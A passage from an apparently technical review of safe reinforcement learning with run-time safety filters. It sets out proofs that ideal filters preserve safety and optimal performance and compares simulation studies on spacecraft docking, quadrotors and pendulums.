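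A constant penalty of 10 makes the policy brake about 1 m/s² harder than necessary. If engineers switch off the noise after training, the policy still executes its mean of −3.52, although it could now propose −2.5 without an override. The squared penalty with weight 1 is so small for minor corrections that the best mean lies slightly outside the certified range, and the noise-free policy would still need an override every time it met this state. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that the weight affects the resulting controller and that there is no guarantee the controller will propose only safe actions.

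One way to avoid these distortions is to penalise the correction to the policy's mean instead of to each sample. Markgraf and colleagues use such a loss for stochastic policies when the safeguard is part of the policy. The loss is zero whenever the mean is certified, so noise alone adds no penalty. It still leaves out the consequences for later steps.

A latched switch violates condition 1, because the RTA layer overrides even certified proposals until the latch releases. It also breaks the assumption that the response depends only on the current state and proposal, since the same proposal in the same physical state can be accepted at one time and overridden at another. The learner may therefore be penalized for a good action.

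A noise-free policy that has learned the boundary can still avoid all this by never triggering the latch. During exploration, however, a single stray sample can incur a large penalty. If the latch holds until the car has stopped from 13 m/s, full braking takes six steps, so a nominal penalty of 1 for each step under the backup adds up to 6. Under the table's assumptions, this would move the best mean from −2.76 to about −3.4, without counting the reward lost to hard braking.

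Designers can add the missing information to the learner's observation. Haroon and colleagues add a flag that indicates whether the RTA layer was active on the previous step. If the switch latches, a flag for the latch itself would let the policy tell the two situations apart and propose the backup's action while the latch holds. Matching the backup's action avoids penalties based on the difference between the proposed and executed actions, but not a penalty for every step the backup is in control.

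## What has been proved about safety and performance

The proof that a safety layer prevents every violation is a short induction that does not involve the policy. The main result on whether the layer makes the policy worse at its task dates from 2025 and applies to an ideal safety layer, so its practical value depends on how close real layers come to that ideal.

### Why the machine stays safe

A disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice, can change where an action leads. Let $W$ be the set of disturbances that the designer has allowed for, and let $f(s,a,w)$ be the state that follows $s$ under action $a$ and disturbance $w$. An action is certified in state $s$ if

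$$f(s,a,w) \in R \quad \text{for every } w \in W,$$

where $R$ is the recoverable set.

With this definition, the induction given earlier for the control cycle also covers disturbances. Suppose the machine starts in $R$ and executes only certified actions. If its state at step $t$ is in $R$, a certified action exists there, and executing it keeps the state in $R$ at step $t+1$ under any disturbance from $W$. The machine therefore never leaves $R$ and never violates a constraint.

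The proof needs all of the following:

- The machine starts in the recoverable set.
- Every state in that set has a certified action, and the safety layer finds one before the controller has to act.
- The safety layer knows the current state, or at least a range that contains it.
- The real next state is always one that the model predicts for some disturbance in $W$.
- The machine executes the action that the safety layer approved.
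- The machine also obeys the constraints between time steps. The induction covers only the moments at which the controller acts, and a fast robot arm could pass through a thin obstacle in between.

Krasowski and colleagues use the same argument for switchover, projection and masking, because the argument holds however the controller chooses among certified actions. It holds even if the policy is untrained or malicious.

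Their version of the guarantee covers an episode of fixed length and requires only that the last state be admissible. A simulated car could therefore be one metre from a wall at full speed when the episode ends and still count as safe. A real car needs a guarantee with no time limit. In traffic, the guarantee also needs a narrower definition of safety, because another driver can hit even a parked car. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often exclude violations that other agents make inevitable.

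### Small risks accumulate

Normally distributed noise can take any value, so no bounded set $W$ contains it. Whatever action the machine takes, some disturbance could push it out of the recoverable set, so no action can be certified and a hard guarantee is generally impossible.

A natural fallback is to require that each step be safe with high probability. If the chance of failure at each step is $p$, given that no failure has happened yet, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ steps is

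$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ equal to 1 in 10,000, this grows quickly:

| Steps | Time at ten steps per second | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 10% |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 63% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 99.995% |

To keep the risk over 10,000 steps below 1%, the chance of failure per step would have to be about one in a million.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, instead control the probability of staying safe over a whole period, such as the next hour. They can compute in advance how this probability depends on the state. During operation, their filter allows only actions that keep the probability from drifting below a chosen level, so it needs to check only an instant ahead. But the period always starts at the current moment. Limiting the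 chance of failure to 1% in every one-hour period still permits a 63% chance of failure over 100 hours, so the period should be as long as the machine will operate.

### The best filtered policy matches the best safe policy

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an ideal RTA layer does not limit a policy's final performance. Many researchers have assumed that overrides hinder learning and limit how well a policy can perform.

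Let $R^*$ be the largest recoverable set, and $C^*(s)$ the set of all actions that are certain to keep the machine in it. As before, $e(s,a)$ is the action that the machine executes when the policy proposes $a$. An RTA layer is *perfect* if, in every state of $R^*$,

1. $e(s,a) \in C^*(s)$ for every proposal $a$, and
2. $e(s,a) = a$ whenever $a \in C^*(s)$.

In other words, it blocks every dangerous action and no safe one. The theorem assumes that a perfect layer exists, that every training episode starts in $R^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the machine, the rewards and the layer do not change over time. It then establishes three things:

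- **Safe training.** The machine never leaves $R^*$, whatever algorithm trains the policy.
- **Convergence.** If an algorithm provably converges on unchanging Markov decision processes with bounded rewards, it also converges with the layer in place.
- **Performance.** If a policy's return with the layer is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with the layer, then the policy and layer together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy:

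$$V^{\text{exec}}(s) \ge V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \in R^*.$$

Training is safe by the induction above. For convergence, the layer can be treated as part of the machine. The machine and layer together form an unchanging decision process with bounded rewards, so the algorithm's existing convergence proof applies. Oh and colleagues add that the proof's other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, must also hold with the layer in place.

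The proof about performance compares two problems. In one, the policy may propose anything and the layer adjusts it. In the other there is no layer, but the policy may choose only from $C^*(s)$. Given any estimate $V$ of how valuable each state is, looking one step ahead produces a new estimate:

$$(T_{\text{filter}}V)(s) = \sup_{a}\big\{ r(s, e(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\},$$

$$(T_{\text{safe}}V)(s) = \sup_{a \in C^*(s)}\big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\}.$$

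Here $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action, and sup means the highest value that the choices can reach or approach. Condition 1 ensures that every executed action is in $C^*(s)$, and condition 2 ensures that any action in $C^*(s)$ is executed if the policy proposes it. Both formulas therefore take the sup over the same set of actions and always give the same value.

Applying either formula to two different estimates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its size. Applying either formula repeatedly therefore leads to a single solution, the optimal value function, which is the same for both problems. A policy's return with the layer is the return from the executed actions, so a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ in the first problem is also at most $\varepsilon$ in the second.

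Restricting the policy to actions in $C^*(s)$ does not exclude any safe policy, because an action outside $C^*(s)$ might take the machine out of $R^*$, and from there no policy is certain to avoid a violation.

For the optimal values to be equal, condition 2 can be weakened to require only that every action in $C^*(s)$ results from some proposal. The ray mask described earlier meets this weaker requirement. It turns a proposal of −3 m/s² into −3.59 m/s², but a proposal of −0.3 m/s² produces −3 m/s². A discrete mask that permits every certified action on its list also meets the requirement, but its optimal value then equals that of the best safe policy restricted to the same list.

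### Eventual performance with the layer still active

The theorem's benchmark is the best policy that never violates a constraint. A policy that is free to take risks might get more reward, so the safety requirement itself can still reduce performance, but a perfect layer does not reduce it further.

The result also concerns performance at the end of successful training, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence open. They give Q-learning with a table of values as one example of an algorithm with a suitable proof, but no general proof shows that training a large neural network finds the best policy, with or without a safety layer. The flat critic described in the previous section can therefore stop a policy from improving without contradicting the theorem. Markgraf and colleagues prove that projection has the same optimal value function whether it is part of the environment or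 part of the policy, but they say this offers limited practical guidance for continuous actions, where training rarely finds an optimal policy.

The guarantee applies to the policy and the layer together. The car in the previous section always proposes +2 m/s² and relies on projection to turn that into the best safe action, −2.5 m/s². If engineers replaced projection with switchover after training, the car would stay safe, but the same proposal would cause full braking at −5 m/s² and earn less reward.

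Adding the layer only after training can also reduce performance. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to take a shortcut through a doorway too narrow to pass safely. A layer added later would stop it at the doorway, where it might keep trying to go through. If the layer had been active during training, the robot could have learned to go round. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason, which is that the smallest correction to the current action is not necessarily good for the return over the whole task.

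Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the theorem to contests between two robots, in which a robot that breaks a safety rule loses immediately. Each robot has a perfect filter that keeps it safe whatever its opponent does. Suppose the two policies are in equilibrium with the filters on, so that neither robot could do better by changing only its own policy. Wu and colleagues prove that the executed behaviour is then also in equilibrium among all safe strategies. The filter leaves a safe strategy's actions unchanged, so a robot that could gain by switching to another safe strategy could make the same gain with the filter on, which would contradict the equilibrium. The proof covers only opponents that also restrict themselves to safe strategies. A robot might still lose to an opponent that takes risks and happens not to break a safety rule.

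### The cost of a cautious monitor

Designers can rarely build a perfect safety layer. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method for finding the largest recoverable set does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Their test tasks have 40 and 72 observed variables, so they used approximate filters.

The proof also shows what happens when a monitor uses a smaller recoverable set $R'$ and certifies only the actions that keep the machine in it. The same steps show that the best return with the layer equals the best return among policies that stay in $R'$. The shortfall is

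$$V^*_{R^*}(s) - V^*_{R'}(s) \ge 0,$$

where each term is the best return among policies that stay in the set named. Further training cannot reduce this shortfall, because the machine never executes the missing actions.

In the braking example, the highest recoverable speed at distance $d$ from the wall is $\sqrt{2bd}$, where $b$ is the deceleration that the monitor assumes. At 20 m, a monitor that assumes the full 5 m/s² permits about 14.1 m/s, while one that assumes only 3 m/s² permits about 11.0 m/s. With the lower limit, a car that has to stop at the wall as soon as possible takes at least 3.7 seconds over the last 20 m instead of 2.8, however well its policy is trained. The loss of performance depends on the task, though. A car parking at walking pace may never come near either limit, so the lower one would not slow it down.

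Overestimating the car's braking is much worse than underestimating it. If the monitor is set for 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3 m/s², a car that starts braking at 14.1 m/s hits the wall at about 8.9 m/s. It therefore makes sense to underestimate the braking and accept a slower car.

A monitor can also be cautious because its designers simplified the mathematics. Markgraf and colleagues call it a mild assumption that the certified actions form a convex set, since designers commonly use a convex subset of the true set. Like the convex masks described earlier, such a subset may cover only one way around an obstacle, in which case the policy can never learn that the other way is faster.

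Zhang and colleagues use neural networks for the safety layer and warn that the theorem is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller". A trained network only approximates a perfect layer.

Perfect training would not remove this problem, because the quantity that their network learns discounts future harm. Suppose an action makes a failure unavoidable $k$ steps later, and that harm is −1 until then and +1 afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formula gives the action a value of

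$$-1 + 2 \times 0.99^k.$$

The filter treats values of zero or below as safe. When a failure is 100 steps away, the value is −0.27, so the filter would accept the action unless it used an extra margin.

The theorem and the induction both assume a safe start, so neither applies to a machine that is already outside the recoverable set, for instance after a hard push. Projection has no solution there because no acceptable action exists. Zhang and colleagues therefore train their layer to choose the action that minimises

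$$\|a - a_\pi\|^2 + \lambda H(s,a),$$

where $a_\pi$ is the proposal, $H$ is the predicted worst future harm and $\lambda$ is a large weight. If $D$ is the greatest distance between any two available actions, the minimising action $a_\lambda$ satisfies

$$H(s,a_\lambda) - \min_a H(s,a) \le \frac{D^2}{\lambda}.$$

If the difference were larger, the least harmful action would have a lower total, even at the greatest possible distance from the proposal. The car's accelerations span 7 m/s², so with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the predicted harm is within 0.049 of the minimum. The bound applies to an exact minimiser, which the trained network only approximates, and to predicted harm, which may differ from real harm.

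### A certificate for the backup controller

A proof can also cover the backup controller alone. Haroon and colleagues use a linear-quadratic regulator as the backup, a standard controller whose command, $u = -Kx$, is proportional to the machine's deviation $x$ from a target state. The backup holds each command constant until its next update.

Their certificate relies on a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of deviation that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else:

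$$L(x) = x^\top P x.$$

If $L$ decreases at every step, the machine is returning towards its target. Close to the target, a linear model approximates the machine's motion, and one update of the backup takes the deviation from $x$ to $Mx$. The change in $L$ is then

$$L(Mx) - L(x) = -x^\top (P - M^\top P M)\, x.$$

So $L$ never increases if and only if the matrix $P - M^\top P M$ has no negative eigenvalues. Haroon and colleagues calculated the smallest eigenvalue for an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. This eigenvalue was positive for all three, so $L$ strictly decreases.

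The condition fails for Haroon and colleagues' quadrotor that moves in three dimensions because its backup updates every 0.04 seconds, slightly longer than the critical interval of about 0.037 seconds. In the linear model, some deviations grow by about 19% per update, or nearly sixfold in 0.4 seconds. They also prove that $L$ decreases if the interval is short enough, so more frequent updates could restore the certificate.

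The certificate assumes that the backup's command is *unsaturated*, meaning that it stays within the actuators' limits. The pendulum's motor can produce 2 newton-metres, and the size of the torque that the backup requests is

$$|10.92\,\theta + 2.88\,\omega|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle in radians and $\omega$ is its rate of change. The RTA layer intervenes when it predicts an angle above 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees). At that angle, the first term is already 1.64. If the pendulum is also falling faster than about 0.13 radians per second, the command exceeds the limit. Episodes can start at up to 0.5 radians per second. Haroon and colleagues describe each intervention as provably unsaturated, but their threshold limits only the angle term. The pendulum may well recover from such a state, but the certificate does not show that it will.

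The certificate also applies only to the linear model. Haroon and colleagues prove a separate result for the nonlinear equations, but it assumes the backup adjusts its command continuously, and it covers only a small region around the target. For the pendulum, the region's radius is 0.116, in units that combine radians and radians per second, so a pendulum that is exactly upright but moving at 0.2 radians per second is outside it. For the cart and the planar quadrotor, the radius is 0.009. Haroon and colleagues say the true stable regions are substantially larger than these estimates.

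Even in the linear model, the angle can exceed its limit while $L$ falls. Suppose $L = 10\theta^2 + \omega^2$, and the pendulum goes from $\theta = 0.10$ and $\omega = 0.5$ to $\theta = 0.16$ and $\omega = 0.2$. $L$ falls from 0.35 to about 0.30, but the angle exceeds its limit of 0.15. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, although they also describe their method as having zero violations of the angle threshold "by construction".

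A different monitor could close the gap for the linear model. Under the backup, the state never leaves the region where $L(x) \le c$, provided the backup's command is unsaturated throughout that region. If $c$ is also small enough that every state in the region is within the angle limit, the region is a recoverable set. A monitor that accepted a proposal only when the predicted state was in this region would satisfy the induction, whereas Haroon and colleagues' monitor checks only the predicted angle and, for some machines, the position. To extend the guarantee to the real machine, the designer would have to include the linear model's error in the set of disturbances.

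## Simulation experiments on training with overrides

In theory, an ideal RTA layer does not limit a policy's final performance. Four simulation studies measured how well ordinary training works with an imperfect layer, which the theory does not cover. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some researchers removed the RTA layer before testing their policies and others left it on.

### Spacecraft docking with and without RTA

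In the largest study, from 2022, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 designs. A seed determines the network's initial parameters and the random choices during training, and two policies that differ only in their seed can perform very differently.

The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock one spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions. For docking, the designs combined two algorithms (PPO and SAC), all four RTA designs (explicit or implicit monitors, with switchover or projection) and five ways of training:

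- no RTA and no safety penalty
- no RTA, with a violation penalty
- RTA, recording the proposed action without a penalty
- RTA, recording the proposed action with an intervention penalty
- RTA, recording the executed action

The pendulum experiments used only implicit switchover and left out the violation penalty. After training, each policy ran for 100 episodes with RTA and 100 without it.

The pendulum was too easy to reveal much. Nearly all the policies balanced it with or without RTA, except for the PPO policies that had trained on executed actions. Docking was harder. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and must come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. On the way it must obey a speed limit that falls with the distance $d$ in metres:

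$$v \le 0.2 + 0.00205\,d.$$

The limit is about 0.5 m/s at 150 m and 0.24 m/s at 20 m. A spacecraft can therefore obey the limit and still arrive slightly too fast to dock.

These are the results for PPO in two dimensions. The last column gives the average number of steps over the speed limit and the average episode length, both without RTA.

| Training | Success with RTA | Success without RTA | Steps over the limit |
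|---|---|---|---|
| No RTA, no penalty | 0.49–0.73 | 0.20–0.47 | 126–144 of 261–385 |
| No RTA, violation penalty | 0.67–0.91 | 0.68–0.93 | about 1 of 697–771 |
| Explicit switchover, no penalty | 0.85 | 0.83 | 155 of 230 |
| Explicit switchover, penalty | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1 of 703 |
| Implicit switchover, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 of 176 |
| Implicit switchover, penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 of 415 |
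| Explicit projection, no penalty | 0.96 | 0.23 | 127 of 137 |
| Explicit projection, penalty | 0.93 | 0.80 | 153 of 391 |
| Implicit projection, no penalty | 0.96 | 0.19 | 115 of 124 |
| Implicit projection, penalty | 0.95 | 0.77 | 156 of 364 |

The first two rows contain ranges because Hamilton and colleagues trained a separate group of ten policies to compare with each RTA design. They trained the four groups in each row the same way, so differences between them without RTA are due to chance. In the first row, success without RTA ranges from 0.20 to 0.47, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two other rows is weak evidence that one design is better.

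### How much dependence training causes

Policies trained with implicit switchover and no penalty docked in 92% of episodes with the RTA layer active and in 34% without it. The matching group, which had trained without RTA or a penalty, also did much worse without the layer, with success falling from 73% to 27%. This casts doubt on the claim by Hamilton and colleagues that such a drop, which they count as dependence, can arise only in policies that trained with RTA. An RTA layer slows down any policy that flies too fast, whether or not the policy trained with it.

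Comparing the two groups without the layer is a fairer test of the effects of training with RTA. Their success rates were 34% and 27%, a difference that could be due to chance, and they exceeded the speed limit for a similar number of steps (148 and 144). Training with an unpenalised RTA layer therefore did not clearly make these policies worse, but it did not teach them the speed limit either, as one would expect when breaking the limit has no consequences for the learner.

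Policies could learn the limit. Those trained without RTA but with a penalty for violations broke it about once per episode and docked as well without the RTA layer as with it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that this was the most effective way to train if violations during training are acceptable. If they are not, they recommend training with RTA and a penalty for interventions.

The evidence for intervention penalties is mixed. In two dimensions, a penalty raised success without RTA under all four designs, most under projection, but only the explicit switchover policies also learned to obey the speed limit. The explicit projection policies docked in 80% of episodes without RTA but exceeded the limit for 153 steps on average. In three dimensions, penalised policies trained with either kind of switchover docked in more than 90% of episodes without RTA and exceeded the limit for about one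 step.

### Why explicit switchover did best

Hamilton and colleagues found that explicit switchover was the best kind of RTA for training. Policies trained with switchover and a penalty docked successfully in 89% of episodes in two dimensions and 93% in three when run without RTA. They attribute this to switchover intervening only at the last moment, which lets the learner explore more freely and collect more varied data, while projection starts to correct the policy earlier.

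The reward figures suggest another explanation. Each step over the speed limit lowers the test score by at least 0.1, and the other terms together cannot bring an episode's total much below −3. In two dimensions, unpenalised policies under explicit switchover averaged −22.5 even with the RTA layer active. The spacecraft must therefore have exceeded the limit on many steps, though probably not by much, since its average speed was close to the limit.

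The paper lists two penalties for the penalised designs: 0.001 for each override and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. Under explicit switchover, the learner apparently received both. Under implicit switchover in two dimensions, unpenalised policies averaged +2.0 with the layer active, so speeding was rare or absent and the penalty for an override was only 0.001. The penalty also did least to remove dependence on the layer in this design. The advantage of explicit switchover may therefore come partly from a penalty about a hundred times larger. In three dimensions, where implicit switchover also let the spacecraft exceed the limit, the two kinds of switchover did equally well.

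In the three-dimensional spacecraft docking task, the implicit projection layer overrode practically every action, so it controlled the spacecraft whatever the policy proposed. While the layer was active, policies from all three ways of training with RTA had exactly the same average return and episode length, and docked in 3% of episodes. Policies trained with only a violation penalty docked in 80% of episodes without the layer and 3% with it. The low docking rate was therefore due to a fault in this layer, and is weak evidence about projection as a method.

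Recording the executed action worked very badly for PPO. The resulting policies succeeded in at most 3% of docking episodes, and on the pendulum they scored 307 out of 1,000 without RTA, compared with about 988 for the other PPO policies. SAC scored 985 on the pendulum when trained on executed actions. Hamilton and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to too little exploration near the safety boundary. The results also fit the earlier point that executed actions are unsuitable data for on-policy updates such as PPO's.

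### Penalty size on a simulated quadrotor

The docking study left the size of the penalty for later work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied it in 2024 with a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. It made 50 decisions per second and earned a reward of at most 1 for each, so the highest possible return was 250. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break the constraints.

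The safety filter, a form of projection, searched at each step for a sequence of 20 actions that would take the drone to a safe set of states, and changed the proposed action as little as possible. The researchers changed ordinary PPO training in three ways: they filtered the actions, penalised the squared correction, and started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe sequence. They trained each version with five seeds and tested it from 100 starting states.

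| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Change in rotor commands | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Filtered, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filtered, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
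| Filtered, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The ordinary policy, trained without a filter or a penalty, had a return of 222 on its own and 200 with the filter on, a loss of about 10%. Some of this loss came from obeying the constraints, because an unfiltered drone can follow the path outside the permitted space. But the policies trained with the filter reached 214 under the same constraints, so much of the loss came from the mismatch between policy and filter.

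With a penalty weight of 1, filtered training increased the return by 7% over ordinary training and cut the rotor commands' rate of change by 54%, which means less chattering. Ordinary training with a violation penalty is a fairer comparison. It produced a policy that came within 2% of the best filtered return, and its commands were smoother than those of the filtered policy with weight 1. The returns also varied by about 14 between seeds and starting states, so a difference of 4 is small.

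The penalty weight strongly affected how well the policies performed after the filter was removed. At weights of 0.1 and 1, they could hardly fly the course without it. At 10, they did as well without the filter as with it on average, although results varied widely (a standard deviation of 50). Raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced the return with the filter on by less than 2%. At 100 the reduction was about 5%, which suggests that a very large penalty makes a policy more cautious than necessary.

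Every version broke the constraints when the filter was off, even those that earned a high return, though larger penalties reduced the number of violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise leaving the filter on even after training with a penalty. During training, the filtered versions also broke constraints on about one step in 450, because they had softened the constraints so that the filter's optimisation always had a solution. The researchers recorded no violations in the final tests with the filter on.

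### Fewer training steps, but slower ones

Filtering can help a learner by reducing the time it spends in states where it has already failed. In the quadrotor study, versions that combined filtering with safe starting states reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that ordinary training needed, and passed a return of 200 in 40% of the steps. The fastest version with a violation penalty needed 7 times as many steps as the best filtered version on the first measure and 1.8 times as many on the second.

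However, each filtered step took 11.6 to 14.6 milliseconds to compute, compared with 2.3 in ordinary training, because the filter solved an optimisation problem every time. If filtering makes each step five times slower, cutting the number of steps tenfold halves the computing time, but cutting it 2.5-fold doubles the computing time. By this estimate, filtering produces a reasonable policy sooner but takes longer to produce a good one.

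How much filtering slows training, relative to ordinary training, depends on the simulator. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies in a slower simulator that included the drone's internal software, using a simpler model in the filter. Ordinary training took 14.4 milliseconds per step, and filtering added about 2 milliseconds. On a physical machine, each step takes a fixed amount of time and a crash may end the experiment, so training in fewer steps matters far more than reducing computation.

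Oh and colleagues tested sample efficiency in 2025 with a simulated two-wheeled robot from Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the robot drives to a target among four pillars inside a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns more reward the faster it drives around a circle, and it must not cross the surrounding wall. They trained policies with SAC and no intervention penalty, using five seeds and two kinds of filter:

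- The *value-based* filter used a neural network to estimate whether the situation was safe.
- The *rollout-based* filter was an implicit monitor with a learned backup controller. It accepted an action if the robot came to a stop without a violation within 100 simulated steps.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task during the policy's training. The value-based filter allowed some because its network made errors, but there were fewer than with the two unfiltered methods. These were ordinary SAC, with episodes that ended at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), an established algorithm designed to keep the expected cost below a limit.

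In the Circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned faster than the others and finished with a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the task rewards high speed near a wall, so an unfiltered learner often crashes while it explores. In the Goal task, where the direct route is often clear, filtering made little difference to learning speed, and all the SAC policies finished with similar returns.

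These results support the theorem's prediction that filtering need not reduce performance, but they do not test its assumption of a perfect filter. In the Circle task, ordinary SAC and the value-based filter stopped improving at a lower return than the safe policy found with the rollout filter, so a levelled-off learning curve is not evidence that a policy is optimal.

The comparison also excludes the training needed to make the filter. Its backup controller and value function took 2 million steps to train, while the policies trained for 100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task. For a single task, it would be misleading to call the whole process sample-efficient. The extra training is easier to justify if engineers reuse the filter for many tasks with the same robot and hazards. The absence of violations also applies only to the second stage of training, since the backup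 controller had to learn what failure was during the first.

The comparison with CPO is less convincing than the one with ordinary SAC because CPO used networks with 64 neurons per layer and the SAC policies used 256. The paper says that all methods had the same model capacity. Hamilton and colleagues had warned about this sort of problem after trying to reproduce published comparisons of safe learning methods. They found that differences in starting conditions and tuning had favoured the new method, and almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this.

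### Overrides compared with an adaptive penalty

In 2026, Haroon and colleagues asked whether a learner needs hard overrides. Their controllers choose both an action and how long to hold it, and they earn more reward for longer intervals because these save communication and computation. When the RTA layer predicts a tilt above its threshold, the backup controller takes over for the shortest permitted interval.

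They compared this system with two alternatives. One trained with neither the overrides nor the intervention penalty. The other used a *Lagrangian* method, which replaces the override with a penalty and adjusts its weight during training to keep predicted threshold crossings below 1% of steps. All three used DQN and three seeds. The table gives the average time between decisions, in seconds:

| Machine | RTA, best version | No RTA, best version | Lagrangian, best version | RTA, final version | Lagrangian, final version |
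|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.343 | 0.193 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.121 |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 | 0.222 | 0.188 | 0.151 | 0.132 |

The best version is the one with the highest average reward per step at any point in training. When the best versions are compared, RTA allowed clearly longer intervals on all three machines. By the end of training, most of the advantage on the cart and the quadrotor had disappeared, and the remaining differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. Overrides seem to have helped DQN find good policies but not keep them.

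The version without RTA does not test whether policies come to depend on RTA, because the policies in that version never trained with it. Haroon and colleagues also removed the overrides and the penalty of 100 per override at the same time, so this version cannot separate their effects.

The best Lagrangian policies exceeded the tilt threshold on 8% of steps with the pendulum and 35% with the quadrotor. The paper reports zero for the RTA system "by construction", but its proof does not fully support this, as the previous section explained. The threshold is much stricter than the failure condition on these two machines. RTA intervenes at 8.6 degrees on the pendulum, where an episode fails at 60, and at 9.6 degrees on the quadrotor, where an episode fails at 30, so most of these "hard violations" were not crashes. On the cart, where the threshold and the failure angle are both 12 degrees, the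 best Lagrangian policies had no hard violations but acted about twice as often.

The gap disappeared on a more complex machine, a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. The researchers switched from DQN to SAC for this test because the number of possible discrete actions had become too large. The Lagrangian policy held each action for 0.312 seconds on average and the RTA policy for 0.302, and neither exceeded the threshold. A policy trained without RTA averaged 0.310 seconds but tilted about twice as much. Each result comes from only one seed, but they suggest that the Lagrangian method's poor results on the simpler machines had as much to do with DQN as with the lack of overrides.

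Under normal conditions, the RTA policies rarely triggered the layer, with rates as low as 0.4% of steps for the pendulum, 0.04% for the cart and 2% for the planar quadrotor. But when Haroon and colleagues made the pendulum 30% lighter, one policy that had triggered no overrides triggered them on about 30% of steps. A constant push equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum torque raised the figure to 89%. The pendulum stayed up in every test. A policy can therefore appear independent of its RTA layer simply because the test conditions match those in training. Training with masses that varied by up to 40% removed the overrides for the lighter pendulum.

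### Whether dependence matters

Hamilton et al. call a training method effective if its policies perform well *without* RTA. Pizarro Bejarano et al. and Oh et al. judge their policies mainly or entirely with the filter on. The same policy can pass one test and fail the other, as happens in the docking results.

Under implicit switchover in two dimensions, with the RTA layer on, unpenalised policies docked in 92% of episodes, compared with 73% for penalised policies. They were also faster, averaging 483 steps per episode compared with 605. The layer overrode 137 of the 483 steps, probably because the policy repeatedly chose actions that would increase speed and the layer blocked them. This behaviour is reasonable for a spacecraft whose RTA layer is always on. Without the layer, the unpenalised policies had a success rate of 34%, compared with 46% for the penalised ones.

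The same choice seems easier in the quadrotor experiments. A penalty weight of 1 gave the best return with the filter, but a weight of 10 gave nearly the same return and a policy that could still fly the course without the filter. The higher weight therefore offers some protection if the filter fails or has to be switched off, though it doesn't guarantee safety.

Some later studies, including those by Zhang and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, keep the filter on after training. Zhang and colleagues add no safety term to the policy's reward because they argue that the policy can adapt to overrides through their effect on the task. Wu and colleagues report that a policy trained and operated with the same filter learns to choose tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. A policy may therefore learn to avoid overrides without being penalized for them, if the overrides slow it down.

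Yang and colleagues, by contrast, want humanoid robots to work without a filter, because such robots have limited computing power and noisy sensors. In their simulated navigation task, policies trained with only a filter performed markedly worse once it was removed, while policies trained with both a filter and a safety reward still worked. This agrees with the quadrotor results at low and high penalty weights, and suggests that a policy meant to run without a filter needs some safety signal in its reward.

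### Conflicting results for PPO

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that PPO, an on-policy algorithm, gains more from training with RTA than SAC, an off-policy algorithm, does. They argue that PPO relies more than SAC on what its policy has already learned, so guidance from an RTA layer helps it learn successful and safe behaviour. SAC actively explores unfamiliar actions, and the layer prevents it from learning what the unsafe ones do.

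Their experiments are not a good test of this idea. The SAC policies almost never docked, with or without RTA, and the researchers note that the reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind. Both algorithms succeeded on the pendulum, but PPO used a discount factor of 0, and so considered only the immediate reward, while SAC used 0.99. The results show that PPO can benefit from RTA, but not that on-policy algorithms in general benefit more than off-policy ones.

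Haroon and colleagues concluded the opposite, that their method requires off-policy learning in practice. Their PPO policies for the pendulum never averaged more than 0.09 seconds between decisions, compared with almost 0.4 for DQN. Some PPO policies settled near the minimum of 0.05 seconds and never triggered the RTA layer, while others triggered it on up to 80% of steps. The researchers blame PPO's poor results on the large, rare penalties, which off-policy learners can replay.

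The size of the penalty may explain much of the disagreement. In the first study's pendulum task, the penalty for an override was 1 and the highest possible reward per step was 5. In the second study, the penalty was 100 and the highest possible reward per step was 10 at the setting used for most comparisons. Relative to the reward, the second penalty was 50 times as large. It also did not vary with the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained PPO successfully with penalties that grew with the size of the correction, so PPO can learn from penalised overrides.

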